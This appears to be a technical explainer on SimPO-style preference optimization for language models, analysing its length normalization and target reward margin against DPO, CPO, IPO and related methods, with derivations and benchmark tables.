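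To supply the objective that SimPO's reward lacked, Çağatan and Akgün propose maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] + \alpha \, H\big[\pi(y \mid x)\big], \qquad H\big[\pi(y \mid x)\big] = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The constant α sets the size of the bonus. For each prompt, the objective is the average of $r - \alpha \log \pi$ over the policy's responses. One can rewrite this as $\alpha \log Z(x) - \alpha \, \mathrm{KL}[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*]$, where

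$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y)/\alpha}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y e^{r(x, y)/\alpha}$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, had already derived this optimum. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \alpha \log \pi^*(y \mid x) + \alpha \log Z(x)$$

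As in DPO, $Z(x)$ cancels within each pair. The resulting loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

This loss has no reference model, but it sums log-probabilities and has no margin. It is the CPO loss without the SFT term. When Meng and colleagues removed length normalization from SimPO, its length-controlled win rate was lower than DPO's in both Mistral settings, so the derivation leaves out a component that SimPO needs. Çağatan and Akgün acknowledge that length normalization and the margin do not follow from the derivation, and call them post-hoc additions.

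They describe length normalization as scaling α with the length of the response. But if one replaces α with $\beta/|y|$ in the formula for the reward, $Z(x)$ no longer cancels. The difference between the two rewards becomes

$$\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi^*(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi^*(y_l \mid x) + \beta \log Z(x) \left(\frac{1}{|y_w|} - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\right)$$

The last term vanishes only if the responses have equal lengths or $Z(x) = 1$. In the worked pair, with 100 and 40 tokens and β = 2, it equals $-0.03 \log Z(x)$. If $\log Z(x)$ were 20, the term would be −0.6, which outweighs the pair's reward gap of 0.4. (Cutting responses to equal lengths removes the term, but the gains from doing so could equally come from the greater weight on early tokens.)

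SimPO's reward has a consistent reading if one starts from the policy instead:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \exp\left(\frac{|y| \, \big(r(x, y) + c(x)\big)}{\beta}\right)$$

$c(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. With a maximum response length, exactly one value of $c(x)$ works, because the sum always increases with $c(x)$. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log \pi / |y| - c(x)$, and $c(x)$ cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, even if their lengths differ. SimPO with γ = 0 is therefore an exact Bradley-Terry fit.

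Length is now in the exponent, so the same reward gap implies a much larger probability ratio for long responses. With β = 2 and a gap of 0.4, the higher-reward response of two 10-token responses is about 7 times as probable as the other. For two 100-token responses, the factor is $e^{20}$. In DPO, a given reward gap multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by the same factor at any length.

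An objective that leads almost exactly to this policy does exist. Suppose the entropy bonus counts each response in inverse proportion to its length, so that the policy maximizes the average of $r - (\beta/|y|) \log \pi$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi(y \mid x) + \frac{\beta}{|y|} + \lambda(x)$$

where $\lambda(x)$ depends on the prompt alone and cancels. The remaining correction, $\beta(1/|y_w| - 1/|y_l|)$, is only −0.03 for the worked pair. A length-weighted entropy bonus therefore gives SimPO a sounder basis than putting a length-dependent α into the ordinary solution, but it still does not produce the margin.

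Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaDPO*, instead interpret SimPO as DPO with a uniform distribution as its reference model. If the reference model gives each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary probability $1/V$, a response's log-probability is $-|y| \log V$. Dividing by length gives $-\log V$ for both responses, so the reference terms cancel, and length-normalized DPO with this reference model is exactly SimPO with γ = 0. Wu and colleagues also interpret γ as the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the uniform model. That difference is zero after length normalization, so their account doesn't explain a positive γ. They concede that assuming a uniform reference model lacks a solid theoretical foundation.

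### Maximum-entropy training with fresh samples

If SimPO solves a maximum-entropy problem on a fixed dataset, the same objective might work online, where the policy generates new responses during training and a reward model scores them. Çağatan and Akgün tested this on TL;DR, a dataset of posts and their summaries, with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO that compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. They subtracted $(\beta/|y|) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ from the reward model's score, which gives the length-weighted entropy bonus. For comparison, they trained models with the usual KL penalty. GPT-4o-mini judged the summaries against the dataset's reference summaries.

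They tried six sizes of bonus, from 0.01 to 0.5. The learning rate mattered more:

| | KL penalty, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | stable | overoptimized | stable |
| Pythia 2.8B | stable | overoptimized | overoptimized |
| Pythia 6.9B | stable | overoptimized | stable |

The 2.8B model failed even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ and never beat its SFT starting point. The entropy bonus doesn't explain why some runs were stable, since the 1B model did about as well with the bonus set to zero. Entropy tended to rise in the runs that failed and fall in the stable ones.

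Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to what happens when the policy drifts. The KL penalty pulls it back towards the reference model. With the entropy bonus, a response earns a larger bonus as its probability shrinks, and nothing pulls the policy back to where it started. Limiting the size of each update much more tightly did not fix the problem for the 2.8B model.

They also reversed the sign of the bonus, so that training penalized entropy. This stabilized the 1B model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and with a coefficient of 0.05 its win rate was competitive with that of KL-constrained training. This result suggests that the entropy bonus contributed to the failures. At 2.8B, however, no coefficient gave a stable improvement. Each configuration ran with only one random seed, so it may be partly chance that the middle-sized model, oddly, did worst. Chance is a less likely explanation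 for the 2.8B model's failure at all six coefficients.

SimPO does work offline, and Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed dataset and the margin replace much of the reference model's role. When they plotted the reference model's contribution to the reward gap during DPO training of Pythia 1B, it stayed within a fairly narrow range, which a constant like γ could approximate. But the plot shows batch averages, which hide variation between individual pairs, so it is weak evidence that one constant would work for every pair.

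Their offline runs point more clearly to the learning rate. They trained Pythia 1B on the TL;DR pairs with SimPO at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works for DPO, and the model overoptimized at every γ from 0 to 2, more so at larger γ. At 2 × 10⁻⁷, SimPO performed much better, and a suitable margin helped.

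## Length normalization and the pull towards long responses

The main argument for dividing by length concerns what happens when a model trains on summed log-probabilities.

In the worked pair, the chosen response has 100 tokens averaging −0.8 and the rejected one has 40 tokens averaging −1.0. If the reward is the summed log-probability, the chosen response starts at −80 and the rejected one at −40. For the chosen response to match the rejected one's current reward, its average has to rise to −0.4, which raises its typical token probability from 0.45 to 0.67. The chosen response was already more probable per token, so the whole increase only makes up for its length. Meng and colleagues warn that this overcompensation can lead the model to produce degenerate text.

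With the labels swapped, the chosen response starts 40 ahead. With β = 0.1 and no margin, the swapped pair gets a weight of σ(−4) = 0.02, while the original pair gets 0.98. Pairs with a longer chosen response therefore dominate early training and push the model to raise the per-token probability of long text.

Measurements on the UltraFeedback training pairs fit this account. A model trained on summed log-probabilities tended to give the longer response the higher average log-probability, even when the shorter response was chosen. After SimPO training, the model tended to give the chosen response the higher average, regardless of length.

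### Bias in the data, the reward and the text

"Length bias" can refer to the preference data, the reward or the text that the trained model writes, and papers often run these together.

*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the lengths of chosen and rejected responses in the two Llama-3 training sets. In UltraFeedback, which the Base setting uses, chosen responses average 269 tokens and rejected ones 235. In the Instruct data, chosen responses are slightly shorter, averaging 357 tokens to the rejected responses' 366. Some of the difference in UltraFeedback may be justified, since a longer answer can contain more useful information.

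A reward is biased if it rises or falls with length regardless of quality. The summed log-probability falls with length. DPO's log-ratio is zero for every response at the start of training, and afterwards its absolute value tends to grow with length. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) states that the log-ratio itself tends to increase with length, but this is true only if training has made the tokens more probable on average. If training has raised each token's log-probability by 0.02, a 100-token response has a log-ratio of 2 and a 40-token response has 0.8. If training has lowered each by 0.02, the longer response has the lower log-ratio.

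Dividing by length replaces a strong bias towards short responses with a weaker one towards long responses. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B translate and summarize texts and solve math problems, with 2,000 examples from each dataset. Longer outputs had lower perplexity, and so a higher average log-probability. Quality doesn't explain the trend, because translation quality hardly varied with length and longer math solutions were less often correct. One likely cause is that the opening tokens are the hardest to predict and count for less in the average of a long response.

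Biased data or a biased reward can make the trained model write longer answers, but neither has to. The starting model, the learning rate and the prompts also affect length.

### What happens without normalization

Meng and colleagues removed the division by length from SimPO and retrained both Mistral models. AlpacaEval 2 counts length in characters and Arena-Hard counts it in tokens:

| | Mistral-Base: SimPO | Mistral-Base: no normalization | Mistral-Instruct: SimPO | Mistral-Instruct: no normalization |
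|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | 21.5 | 11.9 | 32.1 | 19.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | 20.8 | 13.2 | 34.8 | 19.7 |
| Arena-Hard (%) | 16.6 | 9.4 | 21.0 | 16.3 |
| Length, AlpacaEval 2 | 1,868 | 2,345 | 2,193 | 2,067 |
| Length, Arena-Hard | 699 | 851 | 539 | 679 |

Every score dropped, and the models wrote long, repetitive text. Repetition is expected from a model that has learned to give long text a high probability. After a phrase has appeared a few times, the next tokens are nearly certain, so adding them barely lowers the summed log-probability.

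A badly chosen β may explain part of the drop. A sum over hundreds of tokens is hundreds of times larger than an average, so a β that suits SimPO is far too large for the unnormalized version. CPO offers a rough check, because it uses summed log-probabilities and Meng and colleagues searched for its β between 0.01 and 0.1. Its length-controlled win rates were also well below SimPO's, at 9.8% on Mistral-Base and 23.8% on Mistral-Instruct. CPO has an SFT term as well, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that β is unlikely to be the whole reason for the drop.

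The SimPO paper also measured the Spearman correlation between length and average log-probability on held-out responses, which equals 1 when both rank the responses in the same order. The correlation was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. The SFT model's correlation was similar to SimPO's, so SimPO added little to the correlation that existed before preference training. DPO's correlation was lower than that of the unnormalized version because the reference model's log-probabilities also fall with length, and subtracting them cancels much of the effect.

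These correlations are a poor guide to how much a model writes. DPO has a higher correlation than SimPO, but its Mistral-Base responses on AlpacaEval 2 are shorter (1,477 characters versus 1,868).

On AlpacaEval 2, normalization made responses 18% to 21% shorter in three of the four comparisons, a little less than the "up to 25%" that Meng and colleagues give. In the fourth, Mistral-Instruct's responses were 6% longer with normalization than without it. The gain in quality is much more consistent than the effect on length.

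### The claim of minimal length exploitation

Meng and colleagues state that SimPO "does not significantly increase response length" compared with the SFT or DPO models. Their detailed results for AlpacaEval 2 support this in only one of the four settings:

| | Length: starting model | Length: DPO | Length: SimPO | SimPO, length-controlled (%) | SimPO, raw (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 914 | 1,477 | 1,868 | 21.5 | 20.8 |
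| Mistral-Instruct | 1,676 | 1,808 | 2,193 | 32.1 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3-Base | 1,082 | 1,585 | 1,795 | 22.0 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 1,920 | 1,883 | 1,825 | 44.7 | 40.5 |

On Llama-3-Instruct, SimPO's responses are slightly shorter than those of DPO and the starting model. In the other settings they are 13% to 26% longer than DPO's, and on Mistral-Base they are twice as long as the starting model's. The appendix notes the 26% increase and reports an increase over DPO of around 5% on Arena-Hard. In the tables, the average increase on Arena-Hard is about 9%, with results ranging from 5% shorter on Llama-3-Instruct to 25% longer on Llama-3-Base.

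As stronger evidence, the SimPO paper reports that SimPO's length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw one. Mistral-Instruct is an exception, with a length-controlled rate of 32.1% and a raw rate of 34.8%. The test is also weak, because the length correction raises the score of a model that writes less than GPT-4 Turbo and lowers the score of one that writes more. Across all the methods compared, the two rates are about equal when responses are around 2,000 characters long. A higher length-controlled rate therefore mostly shows that a model writes less than GPT-4 Turbo, and DPO also passes this test in all four settings.

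SimPO still leads DPO in every setting after the length correction, so its advantage doesn't come only from writing longer responses. It also controls length better than CPO, though by less than Meng and colleagues suggest. They report that CPO's responses are 50% longer than SimPO's on average. That is about right for Mistral-Instruct, but the average over the four settings is closer to 26% on both benchmarks.

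### Malladi's argument about biased judges

Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, a blog post inspired by SimPO, gives a different reason to divide by length. It concerns preference data in which a model picks the winner, as in all the SimPO experiments. Such judges tend to favor long responses, and Malladi cites earlier work in which some reward models' scores grew linearly with length. The first premise is therefore that the judge's reward is a length-free reward $r^*$ multiplied by the number of tokens:

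$$r_{\text{LM}}(x, y) = |y| \, r^*(x, y)$$

The aim is to use the judge's labels to train a policy that still maximizes $r^*$. Malladi next assumes that $r^*$ equals the average log-probability under the ideal policy, $\log \pi^*(y \mid x) / |y|$. Substituting this into the logistic loss gives SimPO's loss with β = 1 and no margin.

The title refers to responses that never stop. A language model can assign a tiny probability to each of very many such responses, and the total reward of one may be infinite while its reward per token is finite. Reinforcement learning has long used average rewards for tasks with no natural end.

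Malladi acknowledges that the argument works backwards from length normalization and that other losses may suit biased judges as well or better. There is no reason to believe that $r^*$ follows the Bradley-Terry model, and nothing in the derivation connects the judge's reward to what people want. Malladi calls the derivation hand-wavy and does not offer it as a general guide to designing losses.

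A log-probability is never positive, so if $r^*$ is an average log-probability, then $|y| \, r^*$ falls as the response gets longer, and the judge would prefer short responses. Adding a large enough constant $c(x)$ to $r^*$ for each prompt fixes this, and the constant cancels when the loss compares two responses.

The labels are a harder problem. Suppose the judge does choose according to Bradley-Terry with the reward $|y| \, r^*$. To recover $r^*$ from those choices, the loss has to contain the judge's reward, length and all:

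$$-\log \sigma\Big(\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + c(x)\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big)$$

This is a loss on summed log-probabilities, with an extra term that accounts for the judge's preference for long responses. R-DPO, which Meng and colleagues compared with SimPO, adds a similar term to DPO. On Mistral-Base, it shortened DPO's responses from 1,477 to 1,335 characters and raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 17.4%. Malladi's loss has no such term, so training still treats a response as the better one even if it won only because it was long.

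An experiment in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) suggests that the judge's length bias survives normalization. Qwen2.5-7B trained with SimPO gave shorter responses and had a higher length-controlled win rate when the labels came from a reward model corrected for length rather than an ordinary one. If dividing by length had already removed the bias, correcting the labels should have made little difference.

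### Larger updates for tokens in short responses

When responses differ in length, a loss can give every token the same weight or every response the same weight, but not both. Within a pair, DPO weights tokens equally, while SimPO weights responses equally. *TAB-PO* (2026), a method for extracting structured records from text, also normalizes for length so that examples with many records don't dominate training just because they are long.

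Because each response has equal weight, a token in a short response gets a larger update than one in a long response. In the worked pair, each of the 40 rejected tokens has a coefficient of 0.032. If the rejected response had 400 tokens and the pair's weight were the same, each token's coefficient would be 0.0032, so training would push each one down much less.

Reinforcement-learning researchers have studied this effect in GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. GRPO samples several answers to each problem, compares each answer's reward with the group's mean, and divides each answer's contribution to the loss by its length. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that dividing by length favors short correct answers but penalizes long incorrect answers less. When they removed this division and a second scaling term, incorrect answers stopped getting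 longer and reasoning performance did not drop. Consistent with this, *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B's incorrect answers tended to be longer than its correct ones under GRPO.

The size of the effect depends on the algorithm. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on correct answers with training on incorrect ones and got the same result after removing the length bias. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that correct and incorrect answers roughly balance in GRPO, which limits the effect of the bias. In GSPO, a related algorithm, a cap on the size of updates discards more of the incorrect answers, so correct answers dominate and push responses to be shorter. With the same model and data, response length grew under GRPO and collapsed under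 GSPO. Multiplying each response's loss by its length fixed the collapse and raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, by up to 6.9 points.

SimPO resembles GRPO more than GSPO here, because every pair contains one chosen and one rejected response with equal total weight. It also trains on fixed responses, so changes in the model's response length can't affect the training data. Both features should keep the bias small, but the reinforcement-learning results don't test this directly. They do suggest more caution with data whose rejected responses are much longer than the chosen ones, such as rambling failed attempts at a math problem.

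### Length normalization in DPO

When Meng and colleagues added length normalization to DPO, its length-controlled win rate rose by about six points on Mistral-Base but fell by about five on Mistral-Instruct. Its Arena-Hard score also rose on Mistral-Base, from 10.4% to 15.2%, and fell slightly on Mistral-Instruct, from 16.3% to 15.6%.

Their explanation is that the Mistral-Base pairs have a strong length bias for normalization to counteract, whereas the chosen and rejected responses in the Mistral-Instruct data have similar lengths. They add that DPO's reference model already provides a margin for each pair. This explains why normalization might not help on Mistral-Instruct, but not why it would lower the result by five points. SimPO needed normalization in both settings because it has no reference model to cancel the effect of length.

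Huang and colleagues got mixed results when they added length normalization to their method on the similar Llama-3-Instruct data. Their method is a form of DPO that weights each token by the attention the model gives it when evaluating the response. The length-controlled win rate rose slightly, from 60.8% to 62.0%, but the raw win rate fell from 58.3% to 55.7% and the Arena-Hard score fell from 52.1% to 44.6%. They speculate that a model trained on reward per token gives up some of the total reward.

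Any such comparison also depends on β, which has to be multiplied by roughly the response length in tokens when the reward averages log-probabilities instead of summing them. Huang and colleagues raised β from 0.005 to 2.0, which is about right for responses of 360 tokens. Leaving β at the usual DPO setting would make it far too small, and that alone could lower the scores.

Developers still use length-normalized DPO. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report, describes training a small language model with it at β = 5 so that differences in response length would not contribute to the reward gap.

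### Other uses of the normalized reward

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training data, such as private or copyrighted text, without retraining the model from scratch. One method, NPO (Negative Preference Optimization), treats each text to forget as a rejected response with no chosen partner and applies a DPO-style loss to it. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, replaced its log-ratio with SimPO's reward and called the result SimNPO:

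$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta} \, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

They normally set γ to zero, since a larger value makes the model forget more aggressively and damages its other abilities. They also combine this loss with ordinary training on data the model should remember.

The larger updates for short responses are an advantage in unlearning. On TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, NPO was worse at forgetting short answers than long ones, with a forget quality of 0.58 on the shorter half of the answers and 0.81 on the longer half. Forget quality is the p-value of a test for differences from a model retrained without the data, so 1 is ideal. Over the whole set, SimNPO raised forget quality from 0.79 to 0.99, with almost no change in the model's remaining abilities.

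SimNPO removes the reference model as well as dividing by length, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of normalization. As β approaches zero, SimNPO becomes gradient ascent on the loss, which directly lowers the probability of each text, with each text weighted by 1/|y|. Even this version did better than unweighted gradient ascent, and the two differ only in length normalization.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) criticizes SimNPO because nothing in the method keeps the model near its starting point. In the paper's experiments, models trained with SimNPO often drifted and lost much of their general ability, even when they were also trained on data they were meant to retain. The method remains in use, for example in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026).

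Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, use length-normalized probabilities to stop chosen and rejected responses from both becoming less probable. Write $\bar\pi$ for the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. They add this penalty to the SimPO loss, and to a length-normalized DPO loss:

$$\lambda \left(\log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^2$$

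The penalty is zero when the geometric-mean probabilities of the two responses have the same total as under the reference model. Raw probabilities would work badly here because they are $e^{-80}$ and $e^{-40}$ in the worked pair, so the long response would contribute almost nothing to the total. The geometric means are 0.45 and 0.37. With SimPO on UltraFeedback, the penalty kept the chosen responses about as probable as before, while the rejected ones became much less probable. However, adding the penalty means that SimPO needs a reference model again.

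## The target reward margin

SimPO's other addition to the Bradley-Terry loss is the target reward margin γ, which it subtracts from the reward gap. For a pair with reward gap $\Delta r$, the loss and the pair's weight in the gradient are

$$-\log \sigma(\Delta r - \gamma), \qquad s = \sigma(\gamma - \Delta r)$$

With γ = 0, the weight is one half when the two responses have equal rewards. With a positive γ, it is one half when the chosen response leads by γ. The curve keeps its shape and shifts by γ:

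| Reward gap | Weight, γ = 0 | Weight, γ = 1 | Weight, γ = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

γ is a target, not the guaranteed minimum gap that Meng and colleagues describe. A pair that has reached it still has a weight of one half, so training keeps widening its gap. A pair below γ competes with other pairs for the same parameters and may never get there, especially in a single pass over the data.

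Conflicting labels show the limit more exactly. Suppose a share $q$ of raters prefer response A to response B, and the data contain both orders in that proportion. If $\Delta r$ is A's reward minus B's, the average loss is

$$-q \log \sigma(\Delta r - \gamma) - (1 - q) \log \sigma(-\Delta r - \gamma)$$

If the raters split evenly, the expected loss is lowest at a reward gap of zero for any γ. If 75% prefer response A, the gap that minimizes the loss is 1.10 with γ = 0 and 1.78 with γ = 1. A positive margin therefore enlarges a preference that is already in the labels but can't create one. Because of this change in the optimal gap, SimPO is an exact Bradley-Terry fit only when γ = 0.

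### The margin as a per-token gap

The size of γ means little without β, because β sets the scale of the rewards. Dividing by β turns the margin into a difference between average log-probabilities. A pair's weight is one half when the chosen response's average log-probability is exactly γ/β higher than the rejected one's.

With β = 2 and γ = 1, the target difference in average log-probability is 0.5, so the geometric mean of the chosen response's token probabilities must be $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, times the rejected response's. In the worked pair, the means are 0.45 and 0.37, a ratio of 1.22. To reach the target with the chosen response's mean still at 0.45, the rejected response's mean would have to fall to 0.27. In the four original settings, the ratio implied by the tuned constants ranged from 1.13 on Mistral-Instruct to 2.23 on Mistral-Base.

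These ratios look modest, but over two 100-token responses a ratio of 1.65 per token compounds to $e^{50}$.

*RePO* (2025) writes SimPO's weight with the margin on this per-token scale. If β grows while the per-token margin stays fixed, the weight approaches 1 when the difference between the average log-probabilities is below the margin and 0 when it is above. At β = 2, SimPO is far from that limit. With a per-token margin of 0.5, the weight falls only from 0.73 to 0.27 as the difference rises from 0 to 1. At β = 10, it would fall from 0.99 to 0.01.

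### Home advantage, hinges and squared targets

Meng and colleagues liken γ to the "home advantage" term in Bradley-Terry models. In a model of sports results, the visiting team wins with probability $\sigma(r_{\text{visitor}} - r_{\text{home}} - h)$, where $h$ is the home team's advantage. SimPO's formula has the same form, with the rejected response as the home team. But the home team is fixed before a match starts, whereas SimPO gives the advantage to whichever response lost, so the resulting probabilities don't add up to one. With equal rewards and γ = 1, each response would beat the other with probability 0.27, for a total of 0.54. The margin is therefore easier to defend as a change to the loss than as part of a model of how raters choose.

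Two older methods also set a target for the gap. SLiC-HF (Sequence Likelihood Calibration with Human Feedback) applies a hinge to the difference in summed log-probabilities and adds an SFT term. IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) applies a squared loss to the difference in DPO's log-ratios. With $m$ as the target and $\Delta$ as each method's own measure of the gap, they compare as follows:

| | Loss | Below the target | Above the target |
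|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | $-\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$ | widens the gap | still widens it, more and more weakly |
| SLiC-HF | $\max(0, m - \Delta)$ | widens the gap at constant strength | no effect |
| IPO | $(\Delta - m)^2$ | widens the gap, more strongly the further away it is | narrows the gap |

IPO is thus the only one of the three that treats the target as a value to hit. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was below DPO's in all four of Meng and colleagues' settings. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) replaced DPO's logistic loss with the squared loss in a separate test on Llama-3-Instruct, and the length-controlled win rate fell from 41.9% to 39.5%.

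*ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger drop. Its loss squares the distance between a target and a rescaled version of SimPO's reward gap, but has almost no effect once a pair has passed the target. On Llama-3-Instruct with ArmoRM labels, the trained model reached a length-controlled win rate of 57.5%. Letting the squared loss pull wide gaps back lowered the rate to 21.7%, below the starting model's 24.0%. Zhao and colleagues' result suggests that a squared loss need not do this much damage, so other parts of the ξ-DPO loss probably contributed. Still, both results favor leaving wide gaps alone, as SimPO does.

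### DPO's own margin

Where SimPO has a single constant, DPO has a margin for each pair, set by the reference model. With $g$ again standing for the log-ratio of the two models, DPO's reward gap is

$$\beta \, g(y_w) - \beta \, g(y_l) = \beta \big(\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \gamma_{\text{ref}}$$

$$\gamma_{\text{ref}} = \beta \big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

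$\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ appears in DPO's loss where γ appears in SimPO's, but the two margins play different roles. In the first DPO example, the reference model gave the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −100, so with β = 0.1 the margin is −2. For every pair, the policy's own log-probability difference, multiplied by β, starts at $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$, and any increase from there lowers the loss. SimPO instead uses γ as a fixed target for all pairs, regardless of where each one starts.

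The reference model's margin is its log-probability for the chosen response minus that for the rejected one. There is little sign that this margin is larger for pairs with a bigger difference in quality, so dropping it seems to be no great loss. Wu and colleagues plotted the margin over a training run and found that it fluctuated randomly, which they take as a sign that the reference model distinguishes poorly between the two responses.

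They also tried adding a small multiple of the reference model's margin back to SimPO, and subtracting it instead. With ArmoRM labels on Llama-3-Instruct, both changes raised the length-controlled win rate from 55.6% to 56.3%. On Mistral-Instruct, adding it lowered the rate from 30.2% to 28.6%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 32.2%. If the reference model's margin carried useful information about how far apart two responses should be, adding it should have worked better than subtracting it.

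Zhao and colleagues interpret γ as coming from a reference model. They imagine an ideal policy that ranks every pair correctly, always by the same per-token probability ratio, and length-normalized DPO with this policy as its reference model is exactly SimPO. (They give the ratio as $e^{\gamma}$, but with β in the reward it should be $e^{\gamma/\beta}$.) This reference model produces a positive margin, which Wu and colleagues' uniform one does not. But it is defined only on the training pairs and by the property it is meant to explain, so it restates the assumption behind a constant γ more than it justifies it.

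### Pairs that call for different gaps

Using the same target margin for every pair assumes that every chosen response should lead by the same amount. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) points out that the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that one response is preferred, not how strongly it is preferred, and uses a different margin for each pair instead.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, illustrate the problem with a question about relieving stress at work. In one pair, the chosen response suggests outdoor sports and the rejected one suggests stretching during breaks. In the other, the rejected response recommends getting drunk. A constant γ sets the same target gap for both pairs, although the preference in the first is close to a matter of taste. They also measured the reward gaps of a Mistral model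 under the SimPO objective and found that most UltraFeedback pairs had gaps close to zero. A small gap under the policy's own reward doesn't prove that two responses are equally good, since the policy may not have learned the difference. But if many of these pairs are near-ties, a large margin makes the model learn distinctions that the labels barely support.

The margin is also hard to reach when two responses share most of their wording, and Fan and colleagues argue that such pairs need less separation. Suppose two 100-token responses differ in only ten tokens, and the others contribute nothing to the gap. For an average difference of 0.5, the log-probabilities of those ten tokens must differ by 50 in total, or 5 each. Each differing token in the chosen response would then have to be about 150 times as probable as its counterpart. If only one token differs, as when a correct sum and a wrong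 one share all their working, the ratio would have to be $e^{50}$. Such a pair will probably never reach the margin, so it keeps a high weight throughout training.

Fan and colleagues tested γ on data with small and large reward gaps, using Pythia 2.8B and GPT-4 as the judge. The last two columns convert their margins into per-token gaps:

| γ | Win rate, low-gap data, β = 2 (%) | Win rate, high-gap data, β = 10 (%) | γ/β, low-gap | γ/β, high-gap |
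|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.2 | 31.5 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 46.9 | 30.7 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 49.5 | 30.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

They conclude that γ is better seen as a constraint whose strength should match the data than as a threshold most pairs will pass. They also infer that low-gap data are more sensitive to γ. However, the two columns use different values of β. The failed run had a target per-token ratio of about 20, while the largest on the high-gap data was 1.8. The experiment therefore shows that too large a margin can make a run fail, but not that the type of data caused the difference in results.

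### Training without a margin

Meng and colleagues set γ to zero and retrained both Mistral models:

| | Mistral-Base, γ = 1.6 | Mistral-Base, γ = 0 | Mistral-Instruct, γ = 0.3 | Mistral-Instruct, γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | 21.5 | 16.8 | 32.1 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | 20.8 | 14.3 | 34.8 | 34.2 |
| Arena-Hard (%) | 16.6 | 11.7 | 21.0 | 20.5 |

On Mistral-Base, the margin accounts for most of SimPO's lead over DPO, whose length-controlled win rate was 15.1%. On Mistral-Instruct, removing the margin produced changes small enough to be noise, but the tuned margin there was only 0.3, so the experiment removed much less than on Mistral-Base. The two results suggest that the best margin depends on the setting and is close to zero on Mistral-Instruct.

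Wu and colleagues found a similar contrast with AlphaDPO, which adds a per-pair adjustment to a constant γ. When they removed the constant and kept the adjustment, the length-controlled win rate on Llama-3-Instruct with ArmoRM labels fell from 58.7% to 51.2%. On Mistral-Instruct, it fell only from 32.3% to 31.9%.

### Adding a margin to DPO

Meng and colleagues also subtracted a constant γ inside DPO's loss. The length-controlled win rate went from 15.1% to 15.2% on Mistral-Base and from 26.8% to 23.0% on Mistral-Instruct. Zhao and colleagues got a similar result on Llama-3-Instruct, where the rate fell from 41.9% to 41.7%. When they added a margin to length-normalized DPO, the rate fell from 44.3% to 42.8%. With Llama-3-70B as the judge instead of GPT-4, some scores rose and others fell by one or two points.

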